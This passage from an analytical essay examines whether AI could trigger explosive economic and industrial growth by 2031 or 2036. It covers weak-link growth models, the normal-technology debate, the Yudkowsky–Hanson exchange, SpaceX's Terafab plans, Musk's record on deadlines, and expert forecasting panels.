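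Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to a whole economy. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, which means that plenty of one thing can make up for only a little of a shortage of another. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy. If AI did everything that software now does, with unlimited productivity, output would rise by less than 1 percent. If AI did half of all paid work, which is about a third of the economy, with unlimited productivity, output would rise by just under a fifth.

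The history of computers fits the view that slow steps limit the whole. According to Jones, information technology has stayed below 5 percent of American output since 1985, because its price fell quickly as its use spread.

### Moving people to the remaining tasks

Binder replies that if people still have to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen can help with that one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. By then, AI will probably be able to do the last tasks too.

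His figure comes from the same formula, in which a slow share of 5 percent gives a limit of 1/0.05, or 20. The disagreement is about what happens to displaced workers. In Jones and Tonetti's example of office work, an accountant who loses her job to AI produces nothing afterwards. If all displaced office workers instead moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already in them, the same equation would give a gain of about 48 percent. Buildings and machines would then be the scarcest input, and robots might make more of those.

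The difference grows as AI takes over more tasks. The table shows how far output could rise if AI did its share of the tasks with unlimited productivity. It uses Jones and Tonetti's elasticity and assumes people did all the tasks at the start.

| Share of tasks left to people | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers take on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 5% | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
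| 1% | 7-fold | 720-fold |

Binder's twentyfold figure is lower than the 72 in the table because he makes the stricter assumption that extra output from one task can't replace any missing output from another.

His reply therefore works only if workers can change jobs quickly. Growing twentyfold takes a little over four doublings. If the economy doubles every year, the number of people doing the last tasks also has to double every year, and the adjustment has to finish in about four years, roughly the length of an electrician's apprenticeship. If people consume half of what the economy produces, Binder's technical series gives a doubling time of 26 months, which allows more than nine years for retraining. So his reply works best for a fairly slow industrial explosion.

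Moving people to a slow step also works only where more workers would help. Jones lists ASML's chip-printing machines among his examples of weak links. Even a million former accountants could not soon replace the few specialists who know how to build those machines, although AI might train new specialists faster.

But many of the tasks that AI may never take over have little to do with factories. Jones and Tonetti's examples are comforting a confused dementia patient through the night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. Of these, only the rewiring could delay a chip plant. Binder accepts that human services will become expensive relative to manufactured goods, but he argues that this won't stop physical production from growing. Tasks that limit GDP growth may therefore not limit the loops that the claim depends on.

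Reassigning people may work better in AI research, because a researcher who no longer has to write code can spend the time choosing experiments. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* always leaves some research tasks to humans, yet an intelligence explosion is still possible if that share shrinks fast enough. At the model's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, with 5 percent of tasks left to people and researchers free to move, the limit is about 2,200 times the original research output. A laboratory could approach that limit only with an enormous supply of AI labour and enough computing power for its experiments. At another plausible elasticity, the same 5 percent gives a limit of 72 times, so the share of work left to people is of little use for estimating the limit unless we also know how well other work can substitute for it.

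### Explosive growth that arrives late

The table treats the human share as fixed, but in practice it would shrink. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the gain came from giving machines new tasks, and only a little from making them better at old ones.

They then simulate a future in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. In the first simulation, machines keep improving as fast as private business has since 1950, and average income in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks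 always need people.

Neither simulation allows for AI that learns most office work within a few years. Even in the faster one, machines gain on human workers by only 9.5 percent a year. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) differs from Jones mainly in predicting earlier automation, and so forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The historical figures are also less reliable than they look, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

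Jones and Tonetti run the slower simulation once with a few tasks that machines can never do and once with none. The two economies are indistinguishable for 75 years. If the real economy is like this, we cannot tell from growth figures in 2031 or 2036 whether a weak link is permanent.

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) states its reading of Jones's argument in its title. Jones thinks growth could explode, but slowly, and he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. So he disagrees with the claim much more about speed than about direction. His argument is also about the whole economy, so even if he is right, AI could become far more capable than people inside a few data centres while national income grew at an ordinary rate.

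### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that change will be slow. They separate inventing new AI methods from three later steps: building products with them, getting people to use those products, and reorganising firms, laws and habits around them. They think each step can only go so fast, and they expect the whole process to take decades.

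Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant training and managing workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing it relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

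They apply the same reasoning to learning from experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but the process took over two decades because nobody could safely put thousands of cars that drove badly on the road.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users will set the pace, rather than hospitals and courts. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It also argues that self-driving cars were slow to learn because they needed far more data than people do, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Future AI may not need so much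 data.

The two sides are partly measuring different things, since one counts the people who use AI and the other looks at how much their work has changed. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan counts as a user, but the hospital still works much as it did before. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and were bound to rise, but they show why counting users can't settle the argument.

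Slow adoption is hardly a limit inside AI companies. By August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were already working about three days for every human workday in its research organisation. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their main argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so the argument does little to weaken the first premise. It is a more serious problem for the industrial half of the claim, because the fastest adopter can set the pace only where it doesn't depend on others. A chip maker that adopts AI overnight still has to wait for parts from suppliers that haven't. AI Futures Project concedes that factories present more barriers than offices, but expects AI to help overcome them.

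According to *Lab vs. Life*, the underlying disagreement is about where progress comes from. In AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in a laboratory. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, each advance depends on feedback from people using the last one. If they are right, slow adoption would eventually hold back the software loop too. Mathematics and coding have so far needed little of that feedback because a computer can check the answer, but running a construction site probably needs a lot.

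Kapoor and Narayanan have since moved closer to their critics' position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, though they still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They criticise people who point to a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials delay new drugs, they write, the next question is whether trials can be made faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations or by changing how regulators work.

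Kapoor and colleagues also gave leading AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote. This points to a possible weak link in AI research, because an AI that excels only at well-specified tasks would leave people to choose the research directions. But this is a first result, which the team plans to repeat with better models. The gap may not last, since AI has already learned to do tasks that once seemed to need human judgement.

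It is hard to say what would prove the normal-technology view wrong, because *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes its core as an account of how technology and society affect each other, with no specific impact essential to it. Critics can also agree with some of its predictions. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens rejects the label but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

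### More ideas than anyone can test

In much of science, the slow step is laboratory work. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did in hours the reading and analysis that usually take a research team weeks or months. Robin also identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness, but someone still has to test it. If a two-year project consists of six months of reading and analysis and eighteen months of laboratory work, doing the first part in an afternoon makes the project only about a third faster.

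*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that as ideas become very easy to produce, the backlog will move to laboratory work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to check the large number of AI-generated ideas it expects.

Discovery could speed up even as the backlog of untested ideas grows, because scientists with a longer list can pick better ideas to test. The backlog may also be temporary. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* expects testing to stay expensive without major investment in scientific infrastructure, but governments and companies can build more laboratories if the ideas are good enough to justify the cost. AI can also reduce the number of experiments a project needs. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that even where physical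 experiments set the pace, AI can compare earlier results with far more hypotheses than any one scientist could, and so design a better next experiment. In the formula, needing fewer experiments shrinks the slow share, which speeds up the whole more than making the fast share faster.

AI isn't yet reliable at choosing experiments, though. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) tested AI scientists on an artificial system with three variables, in which the true law included a narrow peak. The AI tended to favour simple curves and measure where its leading theories made different predictions. Those theories all made the same predictions for the gap where the peak lay, so it had little reason to look there. When Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 measured at three or more points across the relevant range, it found the true law in ten out of ten trials. The proposed remedy is to spread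 the first measurements more widely, which sounds like something training could teach.

Some waiting is harder to avoid. To learn whether a drug prevents strokes over ten years, doctors have to follow patients for ten years or trust an earlier sign such as blood pressure. More laboratories and freed-up workers can't make patients age faster. This could limit medicine for a long time, whatever happens to AI. It matters much less for the feedback loops in the claim, since engineers can test a new chip or a better training algorithm without waiting a decade.

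### Permission

Governments and local communities can also keep a step slow on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do from research that it does, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people doing the work. Kapoor and colleagues note that resistance to self-driving cars continues even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

Binder thinks that refusing the technology can delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. If one American state bans the robots, he argues, factories will move to the next state, and if the United States gives up the technology, China will gain a vastly larger industrial base. The same applies to data centres, despite the long lead times in Amsterdam and Tokyo, because a developer that loses a vote in one city can build in another. Local opposition is therefore a lasting limit only if it spreads to most places with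 enough land and electricity.

This argument is weaker for the chip industry. A steelworks can move to a more welcoming country, but chip production depends on specialised firms in a handful of countries, and any one of those governments could hold up everyone else for years. Other countries would eventually build replacements if the rewards were large enough, but starting a chip industry from scratch would take much longer than building a single factory. One government's refusal could therefore decide the outcome for 2031 and perhaps 2036.

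Binder also calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen. But if AGI arrives in 2030, a three-year delay in adopting it moves the start of the build-out to 2033, which is too late for the five-year horizon. It also leaves less than four years of the ten-year horizon, which is probably too little time for electricity output to double.

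## Whether one combined organisation would outpace many specialised ones

The claim's sixth premise is that one combined organisation would outpace the many specialised firms that now build AI between them. The premise is attractive mainly because a company that owned chip factories and power plants would have fewer suppliers to wait for.

### The 2008 debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this question in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, possibly within weeks. He argued that people have improved their tools for thousands of years with much the same brains, but an AI that rewrote its own design would get better at making further improvements.

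Hanson replied with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found tools that help to improve one another, and it plans to keep its improvements secret and build ever better tools until it can take over the world. Hanson thought a sensible investor would not put money into it, because tools have always helped to improve other tools, and these bursts of improvement nearly always run out quickly. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would make his own team better at building computer tools. The team invented the mouse but never got far ahead of everyone else.

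Much of the disagreement was about whether AI projects could trade their improvements. Yudkowsky expected AI designs to differ so much that a part built for one wouldn't work in another. Hanson expected projects that shared their improvements to beat those that didn't. Developments since then have mostly supported Hanson on this point. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and every leading laboratory built its language models on it. But companies may stop sharing. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment partly because the details would show others how to go faster.

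How much secrecy is worth depends on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader after a fixed delay. The table shows how far ahead the leader is:

| Rival's delay | Factories that double every year | Software that doubles every 4.5 months | Software whose doublings keep getting shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.4-fold |
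| 3 months | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 15-fold |
| 6 months | 1.4-fold | 2.5-fold | 52-fold |

The last column uses the example from Chan and colleagues in which each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and gives the gap after 17 months. In the other two columns the gap never widens. So Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if software progress accelerates and secrets last for months. If rivals can copy everything within a few weeks, they stay close behind the leader even during an intelligence explosion.

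### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether there would be a single self-improving AI. He described AI research as a collection of tasks, such as proposing a design, preparing data and testing the result, which specialised AI services could take over one at a time. Each improved service would then help people develop the others, so AI progress could speed up greatly without any one system rewriting itself.

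A common objection is that a single AI that can see the whole project might beat a collection of services that have to hand work to one another. Some current practice looks like a compromise between the two. OpenAI's coding agents are general-purpose models, but researchers give them separate jobs and choose the research direction.

But those agents all work inside one company, and Drexler's account allows one owner to run every service. His argument weakens the case for one all-purpose AI much more than the case for one dominant firm.

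### When firms make and when they buy

Economists have studied the choice between making and buying since Ronald Coase published *The Nature of the Firm* in 1937. Coase asked why companies exist if markets can organise production. He answered that using a market has costs, because someone has to find a supplier, agree a price and write a contract. A firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

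Oliver Williamson later explained which tasks firms tend to bring inside, emphasising those that need equipment useful to only one customer. Suppose a supplier spends $10 billion on a factory line for a chip that only SpaceX wants. SpaceX can then demand a lower price, and the supplier will accept almost anything that covers its running costs. A supplier who foresees this won't build the line without a very good contract. If the chip keeps changing, nobody can write that contract, and SpaceX may have to build the line itself.

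But a division that sells only to its own parent has a guaranteed customer, so it is under less pressure to improve. It also has fewer sales over which to spread its fixed costs. This is why the chip industry split into designers and manufacturers. Most chip companies once designed and made their own products. TSMC, founded in 1987, made only other companies' designs and could spread the cost of its factories across all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says building his own 'TeraFab' chip fab may be the only answer* puts the cost of developing a leading manufacturing process in the billions and the cost of a single factory in the tens of billions. It lists AMD, Fujitsu, IBM and Panasonic among the companies that gave up making their own chips. Intel kept doing both and lost its manufacturing lead to TSMC in the late 2010s.

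AI could make firms larger or smaller. Coase noted that an invention like the telephone can do either, depending on whether it cuts the cost of managing or the cost of trading more. An AI that could supervise a million workers would favour large firms, while one that could negotiate and enforce a thousand contracts a day would favour markets. Nobody yet knows which effect will be stronger.

### More industry means more owners

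The more industry an intelligence explosion needs, the harder it is for one company to keep it in-house. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought think a software explosion could concentrate power in a single company if the front-runner pulled very far ahead. If AI also has to improve chips, the owners of the semiconductor supply chain gain indirect influence, and a full-stack explosion would spread power further.

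Forethought also expects countries with a strong industrial base and permissive rules, such as China and Saudi Arabia, to matter more in that case. The table of leads is consistent with this. If factories double once a year, a company three months ahead of its rivals has only about a fifth more factories.

The case for a single winner is strongest if software advances first and industry matters little at the beginning. In Forethought's fastest scenario, a large software explosion lasts a few months and produces technology that greatly shortens the delays in making chips and building factories. The company that led the software stage would enter the industrial stage with a huge advantage, and could probably hire or buy much of the industry it needed. If software stalls early and growth has to wait for factories, no company starts with that advantage.

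### What SpaceX has already shown

Hanson's UberTool looks a lot like the company that SpaceX describes to investors. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the 1 June version of its prospectus, gives electricity supply as a main reason for the merger with xAI in February. American power generation was almost flat for 15 years and has since grown by less than 3 percent a year, too slowly for the data centres that AI companies want. SpaceX proposes to put data centres in orbit, where it says solar panels can produce more than five times as much energy per unit of area as on Earth. It has the rockets and satellite factories, and xAI has the models. SpaceX argues that chips, buildings and power limit AI, and that "the future of AI will be determined by the control of the physical stack".

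The company's strong record in rockets supports this kind of argument. It designs, builds and flies its own rockets, and about 540 of its roughly 650 orbital launches by March 2026 used one that had flown before. One booster has flown 34 times. According to NASA figures in the prospectus, even the first version of Falcon 9, the company's main rocket, cut the cost of reaching orbit by about 85 percent. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) estimated that it carries about 2,500 tons to orbit a year, compared with about 300 for the rest of the world.

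That is a clear case of one integrated firm outpacing many specialised ones. It also involves a feedback loop: cheap launches made the Starlink satellite internet service possible, and Starlink's income helps to pay for better rockets. Most of the mass SpaceX launches is its own satellites, so the comparison somewhat overstates its lead, but no rival has come close. Secrecy doesn't explain that lead if Musk is right that SpaceX doesn't use patents to block competitors and encourages them to copy it. Hanson's trade in improvements has worked much less well for rockets than for AI models.

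Rockets may be an easy case, however. The prospectus itself describes the launch industry before SpaceX as stagnant and averse to risk, which chip making is not. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* reports that TSMC has nearly 20 factories under way around the world. TSMC can therefore apply what it learns at one site to the next while SpaceX is still building its first chip factory.

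### Terafab

At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk raised the idea of building his own chip factory. He said his existing suppliers couldn't make enough chips even in the best case. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, warned that matching TSMC's engineering would be "extremely hard".

The project became Terafab in March 2026. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of total computing capacity at the end of September, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026). Terafab's goal is to add a terawatt a year, about 590 times that amount. A terawatt is roughly twice the average output of all American power plants, which explains the interest in orbit.

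Terafab would make, package and test processors and memory in one building. Sözcü's *Dünyanın en değerli binası ilmek ilmek inşa ediliyor* reports that this is meant to speed up the development of new processors considerably. A company that designs chips for someone else to make usually waits months to get the first ones back. If Terafab cut that wait to weeks, engineers could correct mistakes and try again several times in the months they now wait for one result. This is the best engineering argument for the project, and it doesn't depend on reaching a terawatt of output.

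The published costs have varied with the stage of the project. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) reports a May filing for $55 billion, which could rise to as much as $119 billion. Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* reports that in August the governor announced an initial investment of $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs at a site in Grimes County. The smaller sum pays for a first phase, so it isn't necessarily a cut.

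Even the largest sum, $119 billion, looks small for what Musk plans. Tom's Hardware estimates that advanced factory space for 20,000 wafers a month (the silicon discs on which manufacturers print chips) costs $25 billion to $35 billion. At that price, $16.8 billion wouldn't pay for even 20,000 wafers a month, and $119 billion would pay for 68,000 to 95,000. TSMC already has complexes processing more than 100,000 a month, and Musk said that Terafab would be "way bigger". Either he expects to build far more cheaply than the specialists, as he did with rockets, or he will need several times the money.

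TSMC, a specialist, has proposed a factory one county away that would begin construction in 2027, start commercial production in 2031 and reach full operation in 2032. Work on SpaceX's research plant in Austin began in April, but SpaceX has never built a leading chip factory. If it began a full-scale plant now and matched TSMC's pace, production would start at about the end of 2030, leaving only about a year of output before the five-year deadline.

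### Who runs the factory

Terafab depends on partners who can leave. The June prospectus says that SpaceX and Tesla have agreed only on a general framework and must still negotiate each project's timetable and spending. Electrek (2026) quotes a further warning that neither Tesla nor Intel has to stay in the project. Intel is there to supply the 14A manufacturing process, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* notes that Intel's place would be in doubt if TSMC joined and brought its own process.

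By October, Musk was talking to TSMC as well. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* reports that C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, would take part only if TSMC ran the factory. Musk had offered to let TSMC sublease part of the building, "but nothing more than that", according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).

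This is close to the problem Williamson described. TSMC doesn't want to put its most valuable knowledge into a plant that a customer controls, and Musk doesn't want his supply to depend on a plant that TSMC controls. The talks also suggest that capital and a guaranteed buyer haven't been enough. According to Mint's *Elon Musk says TSMC could join Terafab*, Musk can't easily build TSMC's decades of manufacturing experience from scratch.

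A merger between SpaceX and Tesla would at least remove one set of negotiations. Terafab is supposed to make one kind of chip for Tesla's cars and Optimus robots and another for computers in orbit, and two companies with different shareholders could easily disagree about which to make first. Musk said in October that he favoured a merger. The Korea Times' *Musk's public endorsement of SpaceX-Tesla deal may throw a wrench in talks* (2026) values the deal at $3.5 trillion and says the talks are at an early stage. The Information's *Elon Musk's Terafab Blurs the Line Between SpaceX and Tesla*, published in early December, predicts that the companies will put a proposal to shareholders by the end of the year.

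The deal could still fail. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Wants to Merge Tesla, SpaceX* (2026) reports that committees of independent directors may reject it. Musk also said it would need the support of at least half of all Tesla shares, so unvoted shares would in effect count against it. Shareholders spent years in court over Musk's part in Tesla's 2016 purchase of the solar company SolarCity, which the courts eventually upheld. A merger also wouldn't change the project's largest weakness, since Tesla has never run an advanced chip factory either.

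### Chips from Nvidia, rented to Anthropic

For now, SpaceX buys its AI chips, the most important part of its AI business, from other companies. Musk said in August that all its new computing capacity would use Nvidia hardware. He described Starmind, its planned AI satellite, as essentially an Nvidia computer adapted for space, so even the orbital data centres would start with Nvidia's chips. In its prospectus, quoted by Tom's Hardware, SpaceX had already said it expected to keep buying "a significant portion" of its hardware from other companies even if Terafab goes ahead. Tesla's chips come from TSMC and Samsung.

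SpaceX is much closer to self-sufficiency in building data centres. It had the first part of Colossus II running in 91 days, compared with 122 for the original Colossus. Its total computing capacity rose 3.5-fold in the year to June 2026. Musk expects more than 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and closer to 10 than 5 by the end of 2027.

But competitors use much of that capacity. The AI division's revenue was $7.56 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as in the second (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Most of it came from renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI (Sriram, 2026, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*). Anthropic alone agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to a passage from the prospectus quoted by Willison (2026).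 Sriram adds that rivals' models have so far overshadowed SpaceX's own model, Grok.

The economic loop, in which AI earns the money for more chips, is therefore running very quickly through SpaceX, but the money passes through several companies with different owners. Anthropic's customers pay for Claude, Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing, SpaceX pays Nvidia, and Nvidia pays TSMC. In August, SpaceX's finance chief said new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year. That return depends on a shortage that may not last. The Information was already reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates in early December.

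Renting chips to rivals is hard to reconcile with believing that one's own AI is about to take off, because a company that believed this would want every chip for itself. SpaceX could change its mind, since either side can end the Anthropic contract with 90 days' notice. How useful that option is again depends on the speed of progress. In the accelerating example from Chan and colleagues, the first three months of work improve software about 1.5-fold, but the last three of the 17 months improve it about 15-fold. If SpaceX gave notice only once it saw a tenant pulling ahead, the tenant might complete its takeoff within the 90 days.

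### Musk's record on dates

Musk has achieved enough that people probably shouldn't dismiss his forecasts, though they tend to because he has missed so many deadlines. The table compares some of his better-known promises and their deadlines with what happened. The proportion of successes means little because the table is only a selection.

| Promise | Made in | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of the Falcon Heavy rocket | 2011 | 2013 | 2018 |
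| Satellite internet service | 2015 | About 2020 | 2020 |
| Large battery for South Australia | 2017 | 100 days after the contract | On time |
| New Tesla Roadster | 2017 | 2020 | Production planned for 2028 |
| Cargo flights to Mars | 2017 | 2022 | None so far |
| A million self-driving taxis | 2019 | 2020 | A small service opened in 2025 |
| More than 1,000 Optimus robots at work in Tesla | 2024 | 2025 | Still in development in January 2026 |
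| Starship carries its first working payload | 2026 | Second half of 2026 | September 2026 |

Reusable rockets would top any list of his successes, although he is remembered more for achieving them than for predicting when he would. Starship, the giant rocket that the orbital plans depend on, put its first working satellites into orbit within the period SpaceX had given in its prospectus. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) notes that the flight ended hours early after an engine problem.

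Most of the promises he kept on time were about projects whose engineering was well understood or nearly finished. Two of the worst misses concern machines that have to operate in everyday conditions without human help. In 2019 Tesla was selling cars on the understanding that their computers were good enough for full self-driving. Teslarati reports that in 2026 the company admitted those computers can't drive unsupervised.

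That pattern matters because the third premise depends on robots that cope without help. Tesla has talked of an Optimus production line that could make a million robots a year, about 17 times the number of humanoids likely to ship worldwide in 2026. Musk's companies are good at building this kind of line, but he has repeatedly been wrong on questions like whether the robots will be useful enough to keep the line at full capacity.

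Some of Musk's current promises can be checked soon. SpaceX said in August that its revenue would be running at $100 billion a year by December. That requires about $8.3 billion that month, compared with an average of $4.9 billion a month in the third quarter. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk expects annual revenue of a trillion dollars by 2030, a year earlier than he previously expected. To reach that from its third-quarter level, revenue would have to double roughly every year.

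A five-year delay, like Falcon Heavy's, would be embarrassing but would still leave SpaceX with a remarkable chip factory. It would also push the project past the 2031 deadline, so anyone using Musk's plans to judge the five-year claim should treat his dates as the earliest plausible ones.

### Faster engineering is a different thing

Suppose Terafab cuts the time needed to design and test a new chip from twelve months to four. If each round makes the chip 20 percent better, annual improvement would rise from 20 percent to about 73 percent. That would be an enormous commercial advantage. But if later rounds also take four months and bring 20 percent each, progress would continue at that faster, steady rate. An intelligence explosion would require the better chips to produce better AI, and that AI to make later rounds even shorter or their gains even larger.

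SpaceX's formal statements describe the first kind of gain. Its prospectus uses the term "self-reinforcing" for a business cycle in which cheaper computing leads to better models, which attract more users. Musk also told investors to expect new versions of Grok only weeks apart. Frequent releases are weak evidence of how much each version improves, and they don't show that Grok was responsible for the pace.

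One of Musk's plans could strengthen the loop. SpaceX intends to train its next major model, Grok 5, on all the data the company has produced in 25 years, which he thinks will make it the best engineer of any AI. Chip engineers mostly work outside the AI laboratories, which makes it hard to train AI on what they know. A company that owned both a laboratory and a chip factory could train its AI on its own engineers' failures as well as their finished designs, something outsiders would find hard to copy.

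SpaceX has 25 years of data about rockets but almost none about leading chip factories. TSMC has that factory data and could train a model on it with any AI developer it trusted. OpenAI's work with AMD, Broadcom and Synopsys shows that separate companies can already share enough to improve a commercial chip. If such partnerships work nearly as well as common ownership, SpaceX will gain little from owning both the AI and the industrial business.

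Even a modest difference could determine whether an explosion happens if the loops were close to the threshold. In the earlier example of two weak loops, software and chips accelerate together only if the product of the two links between them exceeds 0.12. Links of 0.3 give a product of 0.09, which is too low, but if common ownership raised both to 0.4, the product would be 0.16. An integrated firm could then have an explosion that its specialised rivals could not. Nobody has measured whether common ownership strengthens the links that much, and SpaceX can't provide the evidence until it has a working chip factory and an AI that improves what the factory makes.

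## What forecasters expect by 2031 and 2036

Nobody can observe such a company yet, so anyone judging the claim has to rely partly on forecasts. Most published forecasts cover only one part of the claim, usually what AI software will be able to do. Few give figures for the end of 2031 or 2036, so this section uses figures for 2030, 2035 and 2040 instead.

### An expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts) and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

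For most numerical questions, each person gives a middle estimate, a low one with a 25 percent chance of being too high, and a high one with a 25 percent chance of being too low. For example, the median expert thought that AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours in 2030, with a 75 percent chance of at least 9 percent. The institute usually reports only the middle estimates, which hide a lot of doubt. According to Murphy and colleagues, about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement among experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

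In 2025, the experts' average prediction was that 23 percent of the panel would choose a "rapid progress" scenario in 2030 as the best description of the world. This figure is easy to misread as the probability of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that 23 percent would choose that scenario, and that everyone else would choose a slower one, would also have answered 23 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out this mistake.

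### AI software

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its panel's first round, in summer 2025, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale from the writer Nate Silver, who puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The table gives the answers from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, along with two forecasts about software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert.

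| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected impact by 2040, 2025 round | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Expected impact by 2040, 2026 round | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Longest tasks AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI completes eight-hour tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Superforecasters changed their answers about twice as much as experts did, and the public hardly changed theirs. Most people changed their answers by less than one level. The experts now give AI a 35 percent chance of reaching level 9 or 10, but that isn't a forecast of an intelligence explosion, since a technology can change the world without one, as agriculture did.

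The forecasts of task length soon became outdated. When the survey opened, AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings beyond that. If the 80 percent measure doubles as fast as METR's better-known 50 percent measure has since 2023, AI will reach eight-hour tasks around the end of 2026, more than three years earlier than the median expert forecast.

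AI also reached the panel's late-2025 coding forecast early. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 33 percent of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

The panel expects AGI to arrive much later. The institute defines AGI as commercially available AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert gives a 25 percent chance that this happens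 by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 20 percent by 2039, three years after the ten-year horizon. Superforecasters' median date is 2047.

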